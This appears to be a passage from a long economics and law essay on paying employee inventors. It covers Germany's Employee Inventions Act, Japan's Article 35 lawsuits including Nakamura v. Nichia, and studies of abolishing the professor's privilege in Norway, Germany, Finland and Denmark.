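An employer can skip the patent application if its legitimate interests require secrecy, but it must accept that the invention is patentable and pay the employee as if the patent office had granted a patent. The payment must also take account of any financial disadvantage to the employee from having no patent. An employer that disputes patentability must ask the Arbitration Board to settle the question.

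The employee must keep a service invention secret until the employer releases it or the patent office publishes an application, even after leaving the company. The employer must also keep the invention secret for as long as the employee's legitimate interests require. An employee can demand payment for a secret invention but cannot publish it. University staff have had their own rules on publication since a 2002 reform.

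DPMA's *Arb.Erf. 02/23* (2025), a settlement proposal from the board, shows how the secrecy clause can work against the employee. He reported an invention in April 2021. The company neither released the invention nor filed for a patent, because it thought the report showed no inventive contribution by him. He applied for a patent himself in November 2022. The board's chair then told both sides that the case could usefully continue only if the company declared the invention a company secret. The employee would have to withdraw his application before the office published it, and the company would refund his costs.

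The company made the declaration but denied that the invention was patentable. The employee objected that employers could use this route to dispute an invention years after the report. The board answered that the company already owned the invention and owed him compensation in principle, but the amount depended on whether the invention was patentable. After searching earlier publications, the board found that it was not, because part of it was not new and the rest was obvious. By then, four years had passed since the report.

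The board reasoned that an employee's salary pays for the technical solution, while the extra compensation replaces the right to a patent, which the employee loses when the employer claims the invention. On this view, a solution that saves the company millions but is not patentable will often bring the employee nothing extra. The Act makes an exception for some technical improvements that give the employer an advantage similar to a patent's.

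### What inventors received

The best evidence on how the Act works in practice comes from *Institutionalized Incentives for Ingenuity*, in which Harhoff and Hoisl (2006) surveyed inventors living in Germany who were named on European patents first filed between 1993 and 1997. They chose 10,500 of 15,595 patents, including all those that had been formally opposed or cited by later patents, because these tend to be valuable. They received 3,346 replies (32%). Their main analysis excludes independent inventors and incomplete answers, which leaves 1,983 replies.

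Inventors received an average of 1.8% of a year's salary for the patent in question, or about €1,080 on a salary of €60,000. About 78% received 1% of salary or less, while one inventor doubled their annual income. Total payments for all of an inventor's patents averaged about 8% of salary, and 18 people received more than a full year's pay. Because valuable patents are overrepresented in the sample, a typical inventor probably received less than these averages.

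Inventors also estimated what their patents were worth. Those who chose the lowest band, under €30,000, received 0.7% of salary on average, compared with 4.0% for those who chose the highest, over €10 million. Payment rose with estimated value, as the Act intends, but much more slowly, with less than a sixfold difference in the share of salary for at least a 300-fold difference in value. This may be partly because royalty rates are reduced on large sales and partly because some inventors overestimate their patents' value.

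Payments, measured as a share of salary, were smaller when more inventors shared a patent and when the inventor had more education. Harhoff and Hoisl interpret the education effect as a sign that senior staff get smaller share factors, which would follow the guidelines. But senior people earn more, so the same sum in euros would be a smaller share of their salary. Company size and field of technology made no clear difference after controlling for the other factors, which suggests that companies apply the rules fairly consistently.

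About 5% of the inventions came from the inventor's leisure time. Inventors rated these considerably more valuable than the others, but were not paid more for them than for other patents of similar value. Harhoff and Hoisl warn that some inventors may have described an invention as spare-time work to make their own contribution look larger.

Company records provide a check on the inventors' estimates. *German employee inventors' compensation records* uses the payments that employers recorded under the Act to estimate what each invention earned. A small group of patents brought in the vast majority of the returns, and most patents had little or no realized value. These estimates were considerably lower than those from recent surveys, partly because the records mostly measure what a company earned by using an invention and leave out the benefit of keeping rivals from using it. Employers also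 have an interest in valuing inventions low, since lower valuations reduce what they owe inventors.

Other data on patent value show the same inequality. Harhoff and Hoisl cite research by Scherer and colleagues, who found that the top tenth of German patents from 1977 accounted for 88% of the total value. An employee deciding whether to spend her evenings on an idea therefore has a small chance of a large payment under the Act and a high chance of almost nothing.

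### Disputes over credit

Among the inventors, 59.5% described the system's effect on their motivation as positive, 28.3% as negative and 12.2% as neutral. Of the 437 who described it as negative, about a third said the payments were too small, nearly another third said they could not see how the employer had calculated the amount, and another 15% complained of late payment or none at all.

Paying each inventor also gives people a reason to argue about who the inventors are. Only 24% of the inventions had a single inventor, and each name added to a patent reduces the others' payments. About 6% of the critics mentioned conflicts with colleagues, and another 6% conflicts with the employer. As recently as July 2025, the Arbitration Board considered who in a project team had been an inventor (DPMA's *Arb.Erf. 11/24*).

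Some earlier researchers had worried most about managers who put their own names on their staff's inventions. In a 1992 study by Staudt and colleagues, 27.9% of inventors complained of this, but only 1.8% of the critics in Harhoff and Hoisl's survey (about eight people) mentioned it. Harhoff and Hoisl conclude that the literature had considerably exaggerated the problem. They may be right, but their figure counts only people who raised the subject when asked for their opinion of the law. They also usually wrote to the first inventor named on the patent, who could have been the manager.

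About 2% of the critics reported a potentially more harmful effect, in which some inventors obstructed colleagues' later inventions because a better product would have ended the payments for their own. Bankman and Gilson predicted a similar loss of cooperation in their argument about bidding for staff inventions. Nine or so complaints are too few to show how common such obstruction is, and people have good reason not to admit to it.

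### Whether payment brings inventions into the open

The Act links internal reporting to publication more closely than American law does, because an employee's report obliges the employer to apply for a patent, and the patent office later publishes the application. If payment makes employees more willing to report inventions, it should also lead to more publication.

An employer does not always have to apply for a patent. It can use the secrecy clause, and if the employee never reports the invention, it is free to decide whether to seek protection (DPMA's *Arb.Erf. 21/24* (2025)). The duty also ends if the employee agrees to that. Bardehle notes that many companies pay a lump sum after the report to buy out the employee's rights, often including the duty to apply for a patent. The employee must consent to the buyout, and the board held in its July 2025 team dispute that an employer cannot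 impose one when it sets the compensation itself.

The statutory payment also gives employees only a weak incentive to report inventions, because it depends on commercial success, which may come years later. Harhoff and Hoisl cite a 1973 study of ten major inventions in which the shortest gap between invention and market was six years. A lump sum paid soon after the report avoids this delay, but in return the employee may release the employer from its duty to apply for a patent, which would lead to publication. Lump sums can therefore increase internal reporting while reducing publication.

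Under the Act, an employer does not reduce the compensation it owes by keeping an invention secret. It may owe more, because it has to treat the invention as patented when an examiner might have rejected the application. This should encourage undecided employers to file for a patent, but the benefit of keeping a process from competitors could easily exceed the cost of compensating one employee.

Harhoff and Hoisl's data cannot settle the question, because every invention in their sample had become a European patent. Their measure of each inventor's productivity includes inventions kept secret but does not separate them from patent applications. A proper test would compare how many inventions employees reported, and how many of those companies then published, under German rules and under some alternative.

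### No comparison group

All the inventors in the survey worked under the same law, so their answers cannot show whether Germans invent more because of it. Harhoff and Hoisl acknowledge that they could not compare the Act with a system in which inventors negotiate their own bonuses. Inventors may also welcome extra money for work they would have done anyway. The survey also could not reach anyone who had been put off inventing altogether.

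Their questionnaire was part of a six-country project, which might allow a comparison with Britain, where employers owe extra compensation only for inventions of outstanding benefit. But the two countries also differ in industries, wages and universities, and no change in either country came at a time that would allow a difference-in-differences analysis.

A study of patents before and after the Act of 1957 would reveal little about the effects of paying inventors, because the Act kept most of the rules of a 1942 regulation. That regulation, issued by the Nazi government's armaments minister, required employees to report inventions and keep them secret, let employers claim them, and gave employees a right to reasonable payment. The government wanted more inventions from workers, especially for the arms industry. The law professor Christoph Ann argues that the regulation was the real breakthrough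 in the German system, though many writers trace the system to a 1920 collective agreement for chemists.

Total patent application numbers don't help much either. The German office received 62,050 applications in 2025, 4.7% more than the year before (DPMA, 2026), but growth in digital technology and electric cars was a major reason for the increase.

### Complaints and proposals for reform

Employers and their supporters mainly object to the paperwork and the uncertainty. Employers must track inventions for years, assign part of a product's sales to each one, and explain the results to staff who may disagree. Critics also argue that the law singles out inventors, although engineers, marketers and production staff also help a new product succeed. Brockhoff, a German management scholar whom Harhoff and Hoisl cite, proposed in 1997 to replace the Act with individually negotiated incentives.

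Defenders reply that the Act gives employees legal certainty, and that negotiation would favor the employer. Because employees cannot waive the payment in advance, it is harder for the employer to underpay them once the invention exists. The employer still gets control, which makes sense because it pays for the patent and can spread the risk of failure over many projects.

The two sides also interpret the low number of disputes differently. The Arbitration Board received only 81 to 95 requests a year from 2000 to 2002, when the Act applied to at least 300,000 patents in force. Manly (1978) saw the low number of disputes as a sign that the system worked, while Giummo (2003) thought employees were unwilling to risk their careers by challenging their employer. Some employees may also not know their rights. In a 1996 survey of 116 inventors, 13% were poorly informed about the Act. The board's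 figures also miss some disputes because former employees can go directly to court.

The German chemical industry's main association has been lobbying to reform the Act. It sent a statement to the ministries of justice, research and economic affairs in May 2025, and its entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, *Reform des Arbeitnehmererfinderrechts* (2025), was still current on 30 June 2026. The entry describes the aim only as reform of the law on employee inventions. Parliament had most recently amended the Act in 2021, as part of a law about firms of lawyers and tax advisers, according to the legal commentary *Handkommentar Arbeitsrecht* (2022).

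## Japan's lawsuits over pay for inventions

Japan, like Germany, requires employers to pay for the inventions they take over from their staff, but its law has no formula for the amount. Article 35 of the Patent Act required only "reasonable remuneration". For decades companies decided what was reasonable, and they often paid a few thousand yen. Then inventors began to sue, and from 2001 the higher courts held that judges could set the amount. Many companies responded by raising their payments. The rulings did not change who owned the inventions, so they offer a rare chance to study the effect of pay alone.

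### Article 35

*Incentive Pay or Windfalls* (Onishi and Owan, 2010), an economic study of Japanese payment schemes, traces inventors' right to reasonable remuneration to a 1921 revision of Japan's Patent Law. The revision also gave employees ownership of their inventions, which the 1909 law had given to employers. These provisions became Article 35 in 1959 with little change.

The article covers inventions that fall within the employer's business and result from the employee's duties, much like service inventions in Germany. The employee owns such an invention at first, and the employer may use it for free, as with an American shop right. The employer can take exclusive rights through a contract or its own staff regulations, but it then owes the employee remuneration.

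Japanese law goes further than California's by voiding any advance claim an employer makes to an invention outside the employee's duties. If an accountant at a chemical company invented a new compound at home, she would keep it in Japan but could lose it in California, because the compound relates to her employer's business.

Employers long treated the payment as a formality. In a 1956 survey of companies that belonged to a patent owners' association, about a third had no rules on paying inventors. Thirty years later, 93.3% of 300 companies with many patents paid inventors something when they filed or registered a patent, but only 60.1% had schemes that tied payment to what the patent earned. Onishi and Owan doubt that employees could ask for more without risking their careers.

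### The Olympus rulings

An engineer named Tanaka worked on video discs at the optical equipment maker Olympus from 1973 to 1978. He invented a pickup device, the part of a player that reads the disc. Olympus took over the rights under its staff regulations and later licensed the patent to other manufacturers as part of a group of patents. According to Managing IP's *Inventors rise up to claim their rights*, the group earned about ¥13 billion.

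Olympus paid Tanaka ¥3,000 when it applied for the patent, ¥8,000 when the patent office registered it and ¥200,000 out of the licence income in 1992. Its regulations capped the payment from licence income at ¥1 million. He retired in 1994 and sued the following March, claiming about ¥200 million. The courts decided that ¥2.5 million was reasonable and ordered Olympus to pay the remaining ¥2,289,000.

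That is only about 0.02% of the licence income, but employers worried far more about the courts' reasoning than about the sum. The Tokyo High Court in May 2001 and the Supreme Court in April 2003 both held that an employer could not settle the amount through its own rules. The Supreme Court explained that nobody can determine the price of an invention before it exists, because its content and value are still unknown (English translation published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). A payment under company rules therefore counts only as part of the reasonable amount, and the inventor can sue for the rest.

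In Aghion and Tirole's theory, the two sides bargain over the price once the invention exists. Under the Olympus rulings, a judge could set the price instead. The time limit for suing ran from the date the company's rules set for payment, which could be many years after the invention. A company could therefore build a business on an invention without knowing what it would eventually owe the inventor.

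The Supreme Court also confirmed that an employer could take ownership of an invention through staff regulations, whether or not the employee wanted to transfer it. Olympus kept its patent throughout.

### Nakamura v. Nichia

The best-known case concerned the blue light-emitting diode (LED), which engineers wanted because it could be combined with red and green LEDs to replace ordinary light bulbs. Shuji Nakamura joined the Japanese company Nichia in 1979 and developed a way of growing the crystal layers for blue LEDs from vapour. He ignored written orders from his superiors to stop working on blue LEDs, according to Physics World's *Laser pioneer loses court battle*. Nichia paid him ¥10,000 for each patent application and another ¥10,000 when the patent was granted. Its annual sales rose from just over ¥20 billion to ¥80 billion in 2001, and about 60% came from products based on this technology.

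Nakamura sued in August 2001, claiming both money and ownership of one patent. In September 2002 the Tokyo District Court held that the patent belonged to Nichia, because he had accepted the ¥20,000 and had not objected for more than ten years. The court then considered how much Nichia owed him.

Nakamura's ownership claim could have been worth a great deal. If he had won, he could have licensed the invention to Nichia's competitors, though Nichia could still have used it under Article 35. As in Anton and Yao's model, Nichia would then have had a reason to pay him not to. Once he lost, he could only ask a court to put a value on his work.

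In January 2004 the court valued his contribution at ¥60.4 billion and awarded him ¥20 billion (about $190 million), which was all he had claimed by then. LEDs Magazine's *Nichia settles patent dispute with former researcher* reported that the court based its estimate on Nichia's sales and on what it might have earned by licensing a key patent. Nichia appealed, and in January 2005 the two sides accepted a settlement of about ¥843 million mediated by the Tokyo High Court. According to *Nichia* (2005), a trade-press report on the settlement, the High Court had set a value of ¥608 million on all his inventions at the company, and the rest of the settlement was compensation for late payment.

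| | District Court, 2004 | High Court settlement, 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions covered | One key patent | All his inventions at Nichia |
| Nichia's gain from them | about ¥121 billion | about ¥12 billion |
| Inventor's share | 50% | 5% |
| Value of his contribution | ¥60.4 billion | ¥608 million |
| Payment | ¥20 billion | about ¥843 million |

The two valuations differ by a factor of about 100. The inventor's share accounts for a factor of ten, and the estimate of Nichia's gain accounts for another factor of ten, although the lower estimate covered more inventions. In the German dispute over a lump sum, both sides used the same formula, but their figures differed by a factor of nine.

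The 5% share followed earlier Japanese cases, according to Compound Semiconductor's *Nichia marches on Nakamura licks wounds and pays lawyers*. The magazine put Nichia's extra profit from blue LEDs at about $2 billion through 2004, 5% of which would have been $100 million. Nakamura believed that the High Court had capped his payment because it feared damaging Nichia's growth. Nichia still thought the settlement excessive, though it was less than 1% of the ¥100 billion profit the company expected for 2004.

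### The move to California and the trade-secret claim

Nakamura left Nichia before any of these rulings and joined the University of California, Santa Barbara, in February 2000. The lawsuits therefore cannot show whether better pay would have kept him. They do show that Nichia's ownership of the patents did not determine what he could do with his knowledge.

Nichia was already fighting Cree, an American LED manufacturer, over patents. In September 2000 Cree pledged $1.2 million to the engineering college at Nakamura's university, partly to endow a professorship that he later held. Cree's lighting subsidiary also employed him part-time. That September, Cree and North Carolina State University sued Nichia over another patent. In December Nichia responded by accusing Cree, North Carolina State and Nakamura of patent infringement and trade-secret theft. Nakamura sued Nichia over pay eight months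 later.

Cree asked the court to throw out some of Nichia's trade-secret allegations, which Cree's quarterly report to investors, *Form 10-Q* (2002), described as "not based on any alleged actual misappropriation". That suggests Nichia was relying partly on what Nakamura might reveal, though the description comes from its opponent. No court decided the matter. In November 2002 the two companies licensed patents to each other and ended all their cases, including the claim against Nakamura, as Compound Semiconductor's *Licensing agreements stabilize nitride optoelectronics field* reported.

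### Higher pay and the 2004 amendment

Japanese courts heard an average of 0.6 inventor lawsuits a year from 1990 to 2000 and 5.4 a year from 2001 to 2005. In October 2006 the Supreme Court ruled against Hitachi, which had originally paid the inventor Yonezawa ¥118,000, about $1,000. Claims Journal's *Japan's Courts Recognizing Intellectual Property Right of Employees* (2006) quoted the company's warning that the decision might "greatly hinder" research by Japanese firms.

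Companies tried to protect themselves by paying inventors according to what their patents earned. Among 347 listed manufacturers that Onishi surveyed, the share with such a scheme rose from 57.3% in 1995 to 86.2% in 2005. Many companies also raised the maximum payment.

Parliament amended Article 35 in 2004 to reduce the uncertainty. Under the new version, which applied from 2005, courts were to look mainly at the procedure and accept the amount a company paid under its own rules if it had negotiated the standards with its staff, disclosed them, and consulted the inventor about the calculation. Onishi and Owan expected that judges might still intervene if an invention earned far more than anyone had foreseen, a description that would fit Nakamura's invention.

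The amendment made companies explain their schemes. An intellectual property director at an electrical machinery company told Onishi and Owan that the company had checked every employee's attendance at briefings and arranged individual meetings for those who missed them.

### Why a bigger share can make inventors cautious

The earlier worked example on shares assumed that an inventor decides only how hard to work. If she also chooses what to work on, more pay can do harm. *Monetary Incentives for Corporate Inventors* (Onishi, Owan and Nagaoka, 2015) models this choice.

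The inventor picks one of two projects. The exploratory one has a higher average profit but is riskier, and the other builds on existing knowledge. She receives a fixed salary plus a share of the profit, and she dislikes uncertainty about her income. A share *b* of a profit with mean *m* and variance *v* is worth *bm* − ½*gb*²*v* to her, where *g* measures how much she dislikes risk. When her share doubles, the benefit doubles but the cost of the risk quadruples. An inventor with no special interest in science therefore chooses the riskier project only if

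*b* < 2(*mH* − *mL*) / (*g*(*vH* − *vL*)),

where *H* marks the riskier project and *L* the safer one. Suppose the mean profits are 10 and 8, the variances 20 and 4, and *g* is 0.5. The limit is then 2 × 2 / (0.5 × 16), or one half.

The table adds the effect of effort, assuming that an inventor with a 40% share works hard enough to add 0.4 to the profit of either project, and so on for other shares. The second and third columns leave effort out because it is the same for both projects and so does not affect her choice.

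| Inventor's share | Riskier project's worth to her | Safer project's worth to her | Her choice | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.79 | Riskier | 10.1 |
| 40% | 3.20 | 3.04 | Riskier | 10.4 |
| 50% | 3.75 | 3.75 | Either | 10.5 or 8.5 |
| 60% | 4.20 | 4.44 | Safer | 8.6 |

Raising the inventor's share to as much as one half makes her work harder without changing which project she chooses. Above one half, she switches projects, and the average profit falls by far more than her extra effort adds.

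Inventors who enjoy exploratory science will accept more risk, but they also have more to lose by switching projects. Suppose an inventor's enjoyment adds an extra 0.5 to the riskier project's profit. With a 60% share, she stays with that project and the average profit is 11.1. With a 70% share, she switches and loses the extra motivation, so the average falls to 8.7. A larger share can therefore crowd out curiosity-driven research even if she remains just as curious.

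Shares of 50% or more are unrealistic for a company, but the limit depends on how much money is at stake. If every profit in the example were ten times as large, the means would be 100 and 80, the variances would be 2,000 and 400, and the limit would fall to 5%.

A more serious objection is that the inventor in the model also shares in losses. In practice the payments come on top of a salary, so a failed project doesn't directly reduce her income. Onishi and colleagues acknowledge that without the assumption of shared losses, paying by results might encourage more risk-taking. Many Japanese schemes capped the payment, however, which reduces the reward for a spectacular success and makes safe projects more attractive. The model shows that higher pay could lead to more cautious research, but we need data to tell whether it did.

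### What happened to patents

In the 2015 working paper, Onishi and colleagues followed 830 inventors at 155 large manufacturers from 2000 to 2005. They measured the strength of each company's scheme by its maximum payment. They judged how exploratory the research was by how many scientific papers and other non-patent literature each patent cited, and measured quality by how often examiners cited the patent when reviewing later applications. They included only inventors who had stayed with one company, so that the results would not reflect ambitious people moving to better-paying employers.

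The estimated effects were small. A tenfold increase in the maximum payment was associated with about 1% more citations per patent and about 1.4% fewer references to non-patent literature, such as scientific papers. The gain in citations was of borderline statistical significance, and it was not significant when the analysis was limited to changes over time for each inventor. The fall in references remained significant in that analysis, and was about twice as large among inventors working on basic or applied research.

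The differences between industries fit the model. In chemicals and drugs, where exploratory projects are much riskier than routine ones, inventors cited less science and their patents were no better. In electronics, computing and machinery, the use of science did not clearly fall, and patent quality may have risen a little.

The published article, *How Do Inventors Respond to Financial Incentives?* (Onishi, Owan and Nagaoka, 2021), was less favorable to the payments. It found that only industries with a high risk of inventor lawsuits had introduced or significantly strengthened payments based on commercial success. In those industries, stronger payments reduced the numbers of highly cited and science-based patents. The article concluded that forcing companies to make such payments could make research less efficient.

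The two versions can be reconciled because the first concerned the average number of citations per patent and the second the number of highly cited patents. If inventors give up their most ambitious projects for reliable ones, there will be fewer outstanding patents, but the average could stay the same or rise. The loss of outstanding patents matters more than the average to a company that depends on a few very valuable inventions, as the German payment records suggest many do.

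Industries with many lawsuits differed from others in more than pay, which weakens the comparison. They probably had more valuable patents to sue over, and they may have been moving from basic research to product development anyway. Onishi and colleagues allowed for separate trends in each field of technology, which removes part of this problem. But a 2002 government survey they cite found that researchers had substantial freedom to choose their projects at only about half of companies. At the others, managers may have cut exploratory work, perhaps because of the lawsuits, in which case the inventors' own incentives would have had little to do with it.

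Like other patent studies, these cannot show whether the rulings led companies to keep more secrets. Under Article 35, the inventor earned the right to payment by transferring the invention, so a company still owed payment if it kept the invention secret. But secrecy would have made it much harder for a former employee to prove the invention's value.

### Inventors who did not know about the payments

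People can respond to a payment scheme only if they know about it. Onishi and Owan matched a survey of companies with a survey of inventors and found that nearly 40% of inventors believed their employer had no revenue-based payments when the company reported that it did. In 2002, only 17% of intellectual property managers thought their staff largely understood the policy or knew what kinds of payment existed.

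Many companies had little interest in advertising the payments. Nearly 90% of the managers in the 2002 survey said the schemes were meant to encourage inventions, but even more said their companies had them because the law required it. Some managers, like the German Act's critics, worried that the schemes were unfair to staff outside research. Onishi and Owan add that researchers might avoid bringing inexperienced colleagues into a project to protect their own share.

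They also tested whether the schemes made research more productive, measured by the number of patents from each project, the inventors' estimates of the patents' value, and whether anyone used the patents commercially. They ran the test twice, once with what companies reported about their schemes and once with what inventors believed about them. They found no evidence of an effect on any of these measures, apart from weak signs among inventors who said that money mattered to them.

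This does not necessarily contradict the later finding of harm. The 2010 study mostly compared people with and without a scheme at one time, while the later work followed changes over several years and looked at citations. But if so many inventors did not know about their own company's scheme, it is harder to believe that the payments alone changed what they chose to work on. Inventors may have responded to the lawsuits, which were in the news. The 2004 amendment required companies to explain their schemes, so it would have given a better test of pay, but the samples in these studies end at about the time it took effect.

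### The 2015 amendment

Another amendment, passed in 2015 and in force since April 2016, changed who owns service inventions. If a company's contract or staff regulations say so in advance, the invention now belongs to the company from the moment it arises. Without such a rule, the employee still owns it first. The employee is now entitled to a "reasonable benefit", which may be money or something else of economic value, such as stock options.

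The change removes the step in which the employee transfers the invention to the company, which prevents disputes like the one between Stanford and Roche. Little else changed for most large companies, because their regulations already transferred the rights to them and they still had to pay employees for inventions.

Nagaoka, Owan and Onishi (2014), in *Incentive Design for Inventors*, expected the reform to give companies much more freedom in how they reward inventors. The studies above use only data from before 2016, so they cannot show whether companies used that freedom to cut payments or to design better ones. The reform would also be a poor test of ownership's effects, because companies chose whether to adopt the new rule and could change their rewards at the same time.

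## The end of the professor's privilege in Norway and its neighbours

The German and Japanese laws affected nearly all employees at once, which left few unaffected people to compare them with. Changes to university rules offer a better test. Several European countries had a professor's privilege, a rule that university researchers, unlike other employees, own their inventions. Denmark abolished it in 2000, Germany in 2002, Norway in 2003 and Finland in 2007. Each reform moved ownership from university researchers to their employers on a known date, while researchers in companies and independent institutes kept their existing rules.

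### Why professors owned their inventions

In Germany the privilege was an exception to the Employee Inventions Act, based on the constitution's protection of the freedom of science and research. A professor could publish a discovery, patent it, sell it to a company or ignore it, even if taxpayers had paid for the research.

By the late 1990s some politicians thought the professor's privilege wasteful. *Individual versus institutional ownership of university-discovered inventions* (Czarnitzki, Doherr and colleagues, 2015) reports that universities produced only about 4% of German patents. Policymakers concluded that professors lacked the time and money to apply for more, and copied the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let American universities own inventions from federally funded research.

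Before the reforms, professors had rarely kept their patents. According to *Knowledge Creates Markets* (Czarnitzki, Doherr and colleagues, 2016), most German professors passed their rights to companies in return for money or other benefits. Iversen, Gulbrandsen and Klitkou (2007) found that in Norway, too, few patents from public research belonged to an individual researcher. So the reforms took an asset from professors and also brought the university into deals that professors and companies had been making by themselves.

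### Norway's two-thirds rule

Norway's reform gave universities ownership of their researchers' inventions and two-thirds of the income. The table shows how this affected a researcher whose invention made a profit of 100 kroner, assuming she paid about half of her own income in tax.

| | Before 2003 | After 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| University's share | 0 | 66.7 |
| Researcher's share before tax | 100 | 33.3 |
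| Tax | 50 | 16.7 |
| Researcher keeps | 50 | 16.7 |

For the researcher, this was like a rise in the tax rate from 50% to 83%. In the worked example on shares, a one-third share was slightly too small to make the inventor's extra effort worthwhile. That result depended on a made-up cost of effort, whereas Norway provides real data.

Hvide and Jones (2018), in *University Innovation and the Professor's Privilege*, used national registers of workers, companies and patents to identify university researchers who founded a company or filed a patent. They compared university researchers with other Norwegian workers, including highly educated people outside universities, to avoid mistaking a general slump in start-ups for an effect of the reform.

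University researchers' patenting rate fell by about half after the reform, and so did the rate at which they founded companies.

The quality of the patents and start-ups also declined. If Norwegian researchers had only given up their weakest projects, average quality should have risen, as in the earlier example about software patents. The decline suggests that they put less work into the projects they continued, or that some of the best ideas went somewhere the registers did not cover.

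Hvide and Jones looked for researchers who had resigned from the university to keep a valuable idea, or who had a husband or sister register the company instead, and found no sign of either. Their checks would miss a professor who quietly advised a company that left her name off the patent, or one who held an idea back until she retired.

*The impact of the abolishment of the professor's privilege* (Martínez and Sterzi, 2021) cites two other Norwegian studies that found smaller declines. Iversen and colleagues saw a drop in 2003 but attributed it to inexperience and uncertainty and expected it to be temporary. Their data ended that year, so they could not have seen a recovery. Spilling and colleagues (2015) found that the share of patent filings with a public-sector inventor fell by only about 1% between 1999–2003 and 2004–2008, and they warned that the economy had changed considerably between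 the two periods. This measure would understate the effect on universities if company patenting was also falling, or if the public sector included many people the reform did not affect. Hvide and Jones's evidence is stronger because they followed individuals and had a comparison group.

However, researchers in Norway lost most of the money from their inventions at the same time as they lost the power to decide whether to patent and whom to deal with, so Hvide and Jones can measure only the combined effect.

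### German professors with and without company partners

Germany's reform makes it easier to tell the two apart, because some professors had established company partners and others did not. Since February 2002, German universities have been able to claim their researchers' inventions, as companies do. A university that claims an invention pays all the patenting costs, and the inventor gets at least 30% of any revenue. That is more than the 20 to 25% share factor typical for company inventors under the same Act, but professors could previously keep everything.

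Czarnitzki and colleagues compared 3,718 professors with 8,294 researchers at public institutes, such as those of the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, which had always owned their staff's inventions. Germany has no complete list of its professors, but Germans put academic titles on patent applications, so the team searched patent records for "Prof. Dr." and its variants. They then had to separate people who shared a name. For example, 979 patents by "Bernd Müller" belonged to 61 different people, only three of whom were academics of the kind they were looking for.

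Researchers counted as having a company partner if a company-owned patent named them as an inventor. The two groups fared differently, judging by their averages for 1995–2001 and 2002–2008.

| Patents per researcher per year | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors with company partners | 0.88 | 0.49 | −44% |
| Institute researchers with company partners | 1.01 | 0.73 | −27% |
| Professors without company partners | 0.20 | 0.31 | +55% |
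| Institute researchers without company partners | 0.34 | 0.37 | +9% |

After allowing for career stage and publications, they estimated that the reform cut patents by 18% overall. Patents fell by 26% among professors with company partners and rose by 39% among the others. They read these percentages directly from their model's coefficients. Converting the coefficients exactly gives falls of 17% and 23% and a rise of 48%, which does not affect the conclusions.

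Their explanation is that the university now decides whether to patent and weighs only its own share of the proceeds against its own costs. Suppose an invention is worth 100 and the parties split it equally. Under the privilege, the professor and the company got 50 each. With the university included, each of the three gets 33. The costs in the next table are invented but follow the paper's reasoning. A professor with a company partner has low costs because the company pays the fees and she has already done the searching, while the university has to renegotiate the arrangement.

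| | Cost to professor | Professor patents for 50? | Cost to university | University patents for 33? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a company partner | 10 | Yes | 35 | No |
| Has no partner | 60 | No | 30 | Yes |

Among professors who had patented before 2002, 78% had company partners, so the losses outweighed the gains.

All German professors faced the same cut in their share, so if only money mattered, professors with and without partners should both have patented less. Only one group did, which suggests that control over the deal mattered too, although professors without partners also had the most to gain from a university that would pay the fees.

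The increase among professors without partners is less certain than the fall among the others. The sample includes only people who patented at least once between 1978 and 2008, and more than a quarter of the professors had never patented before 2002, so their patenting could only increase. The same is true of institute researchers, so comparing the two groups should remove some of this distortion, but perhaps not all of it. Citation-weighted patents, which count for more when later patents cite them, did not change significantly among professors without partners, so the extra patents added little of importance. In the whole sample, citation-weighted patents fell by 27%, more than the simple count.

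Germans had been debating the reform since December 1997, so professors may have adjusted early. When Czarnitzki and colleagues dropped the years of debate and used only 1995–1997 as the "before" period, the overall fall grew to 23%.

The government had also set up regional agencies with €46.2 million to help universities assess inventions and find partners. In their 2016 article, Czarnitzki and colleagues found no evidence that university researchers founded more companies as a result.

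### Finland and Denmark

Researchers in Finland knew about the reform well before it took effect in 2007, unlike those in the other countries economists had studied. *University invention and the abolishment of the professor's privilege in Finland* (Ejermo and Toivanen, 2018) uses data for 1995–2010 and a matched comparison group to estimate that patenting by individual academics fell by at least 29% after the reform. Also counting the period after the announcement as part of the reform raises the estimated fall to 46%.

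The larger estimate suggests that patenting was already weak between the announcement and the reform. Companies and researchers may have avoided starting projects whose results would arrive after the deadline, but that is a guess. The announcement could instead have caused a rush of patents followed by a slump, because professors who expected to lose their rights had a strong reason to file before the reform.

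The best evidence from Denmark concerns biotechnology. Valentin and Jensen (2007) compared Danish biotechnology companies with Swedish ones, which could still deal with professors directly. After the reform, the Danish companies' patents named fewer Danish academics as inventors and more foreign ones. Danish universities' own patents made up for only part of the loss. The companies apparently still wanted academic help but found it easier to get abroad. This may be a drawback of the reform that Danish patent totals would not show.

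| Country | Reform | What researchers measured | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 2003 | Patenting rate of university researchers | about −50% |
| Norway | 2003 | Start-up rate of university researchers | about −50% |
| Finland | 2007 | Patents by individual academics | at least −29% |
| Germany | 2002 | Patents by academic inventors | −18% |

The estimates are not strictly comparable. The Norwegian figure includes researchers who never patented anything, while the German one covers only people who patented at some point. German professors had also often dealt through companies, and agreements they signed before July 2001 stayed under the old rules until February 2003, which may have reduced the reform's effect.

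### Papers, secrets and informal deals

Professors may patent less because they invent less, because they publish their inventions instead, or because they keep them secret. The reason matters to the public. If professors had published what they used to patent, anyone could have used the results for free, and the fall in patenting might even have been a good thing.

The German data offer a partial check on whether professors published or kept secret what they stopped patenting. Czarnitzki and colleagues controlled for each researcher's recent publications, so the 18% fall in patents compares people who were publishing at similar rates. Professors with company partners averaged 2.75 papers a year before the reform and 4.13 after it, while comparable institute researchers went from 1.21 to 2.00. The professors gained more papers, but the institute researchers' output grew faster in percentage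 terms. These figures suggest that professors did not stop publishing, but they do not clearly show that professors began to publish what they had stopped patenting. Paper counts are a crude test, since most papers do not describe an invention and an average could hide a few important ones that never appeared.

The German reform lets university researchers publish an invention two months after reporting it, whatever the university decides to do with it. Researchers in German companies have no such right. The two-month delay gives the university time to apply for a patent first, because in Europe an inventor who publishes before applying normally loses the chance of a patent.

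But a researcher has no duty to report an invention if she neither publishes nor patents it. This exception protects academic freedom, since a university should not be able to force a scientist to commercialise her work. It also lets a professor who thinks 30% is too small a reward keep an idea to herself, which an engineer at Siemens cannot do without breaking the rules. The lawyers who discussed Evan Brown's case in Texas advised something similar, but for employees who had signed a contract to report everything.

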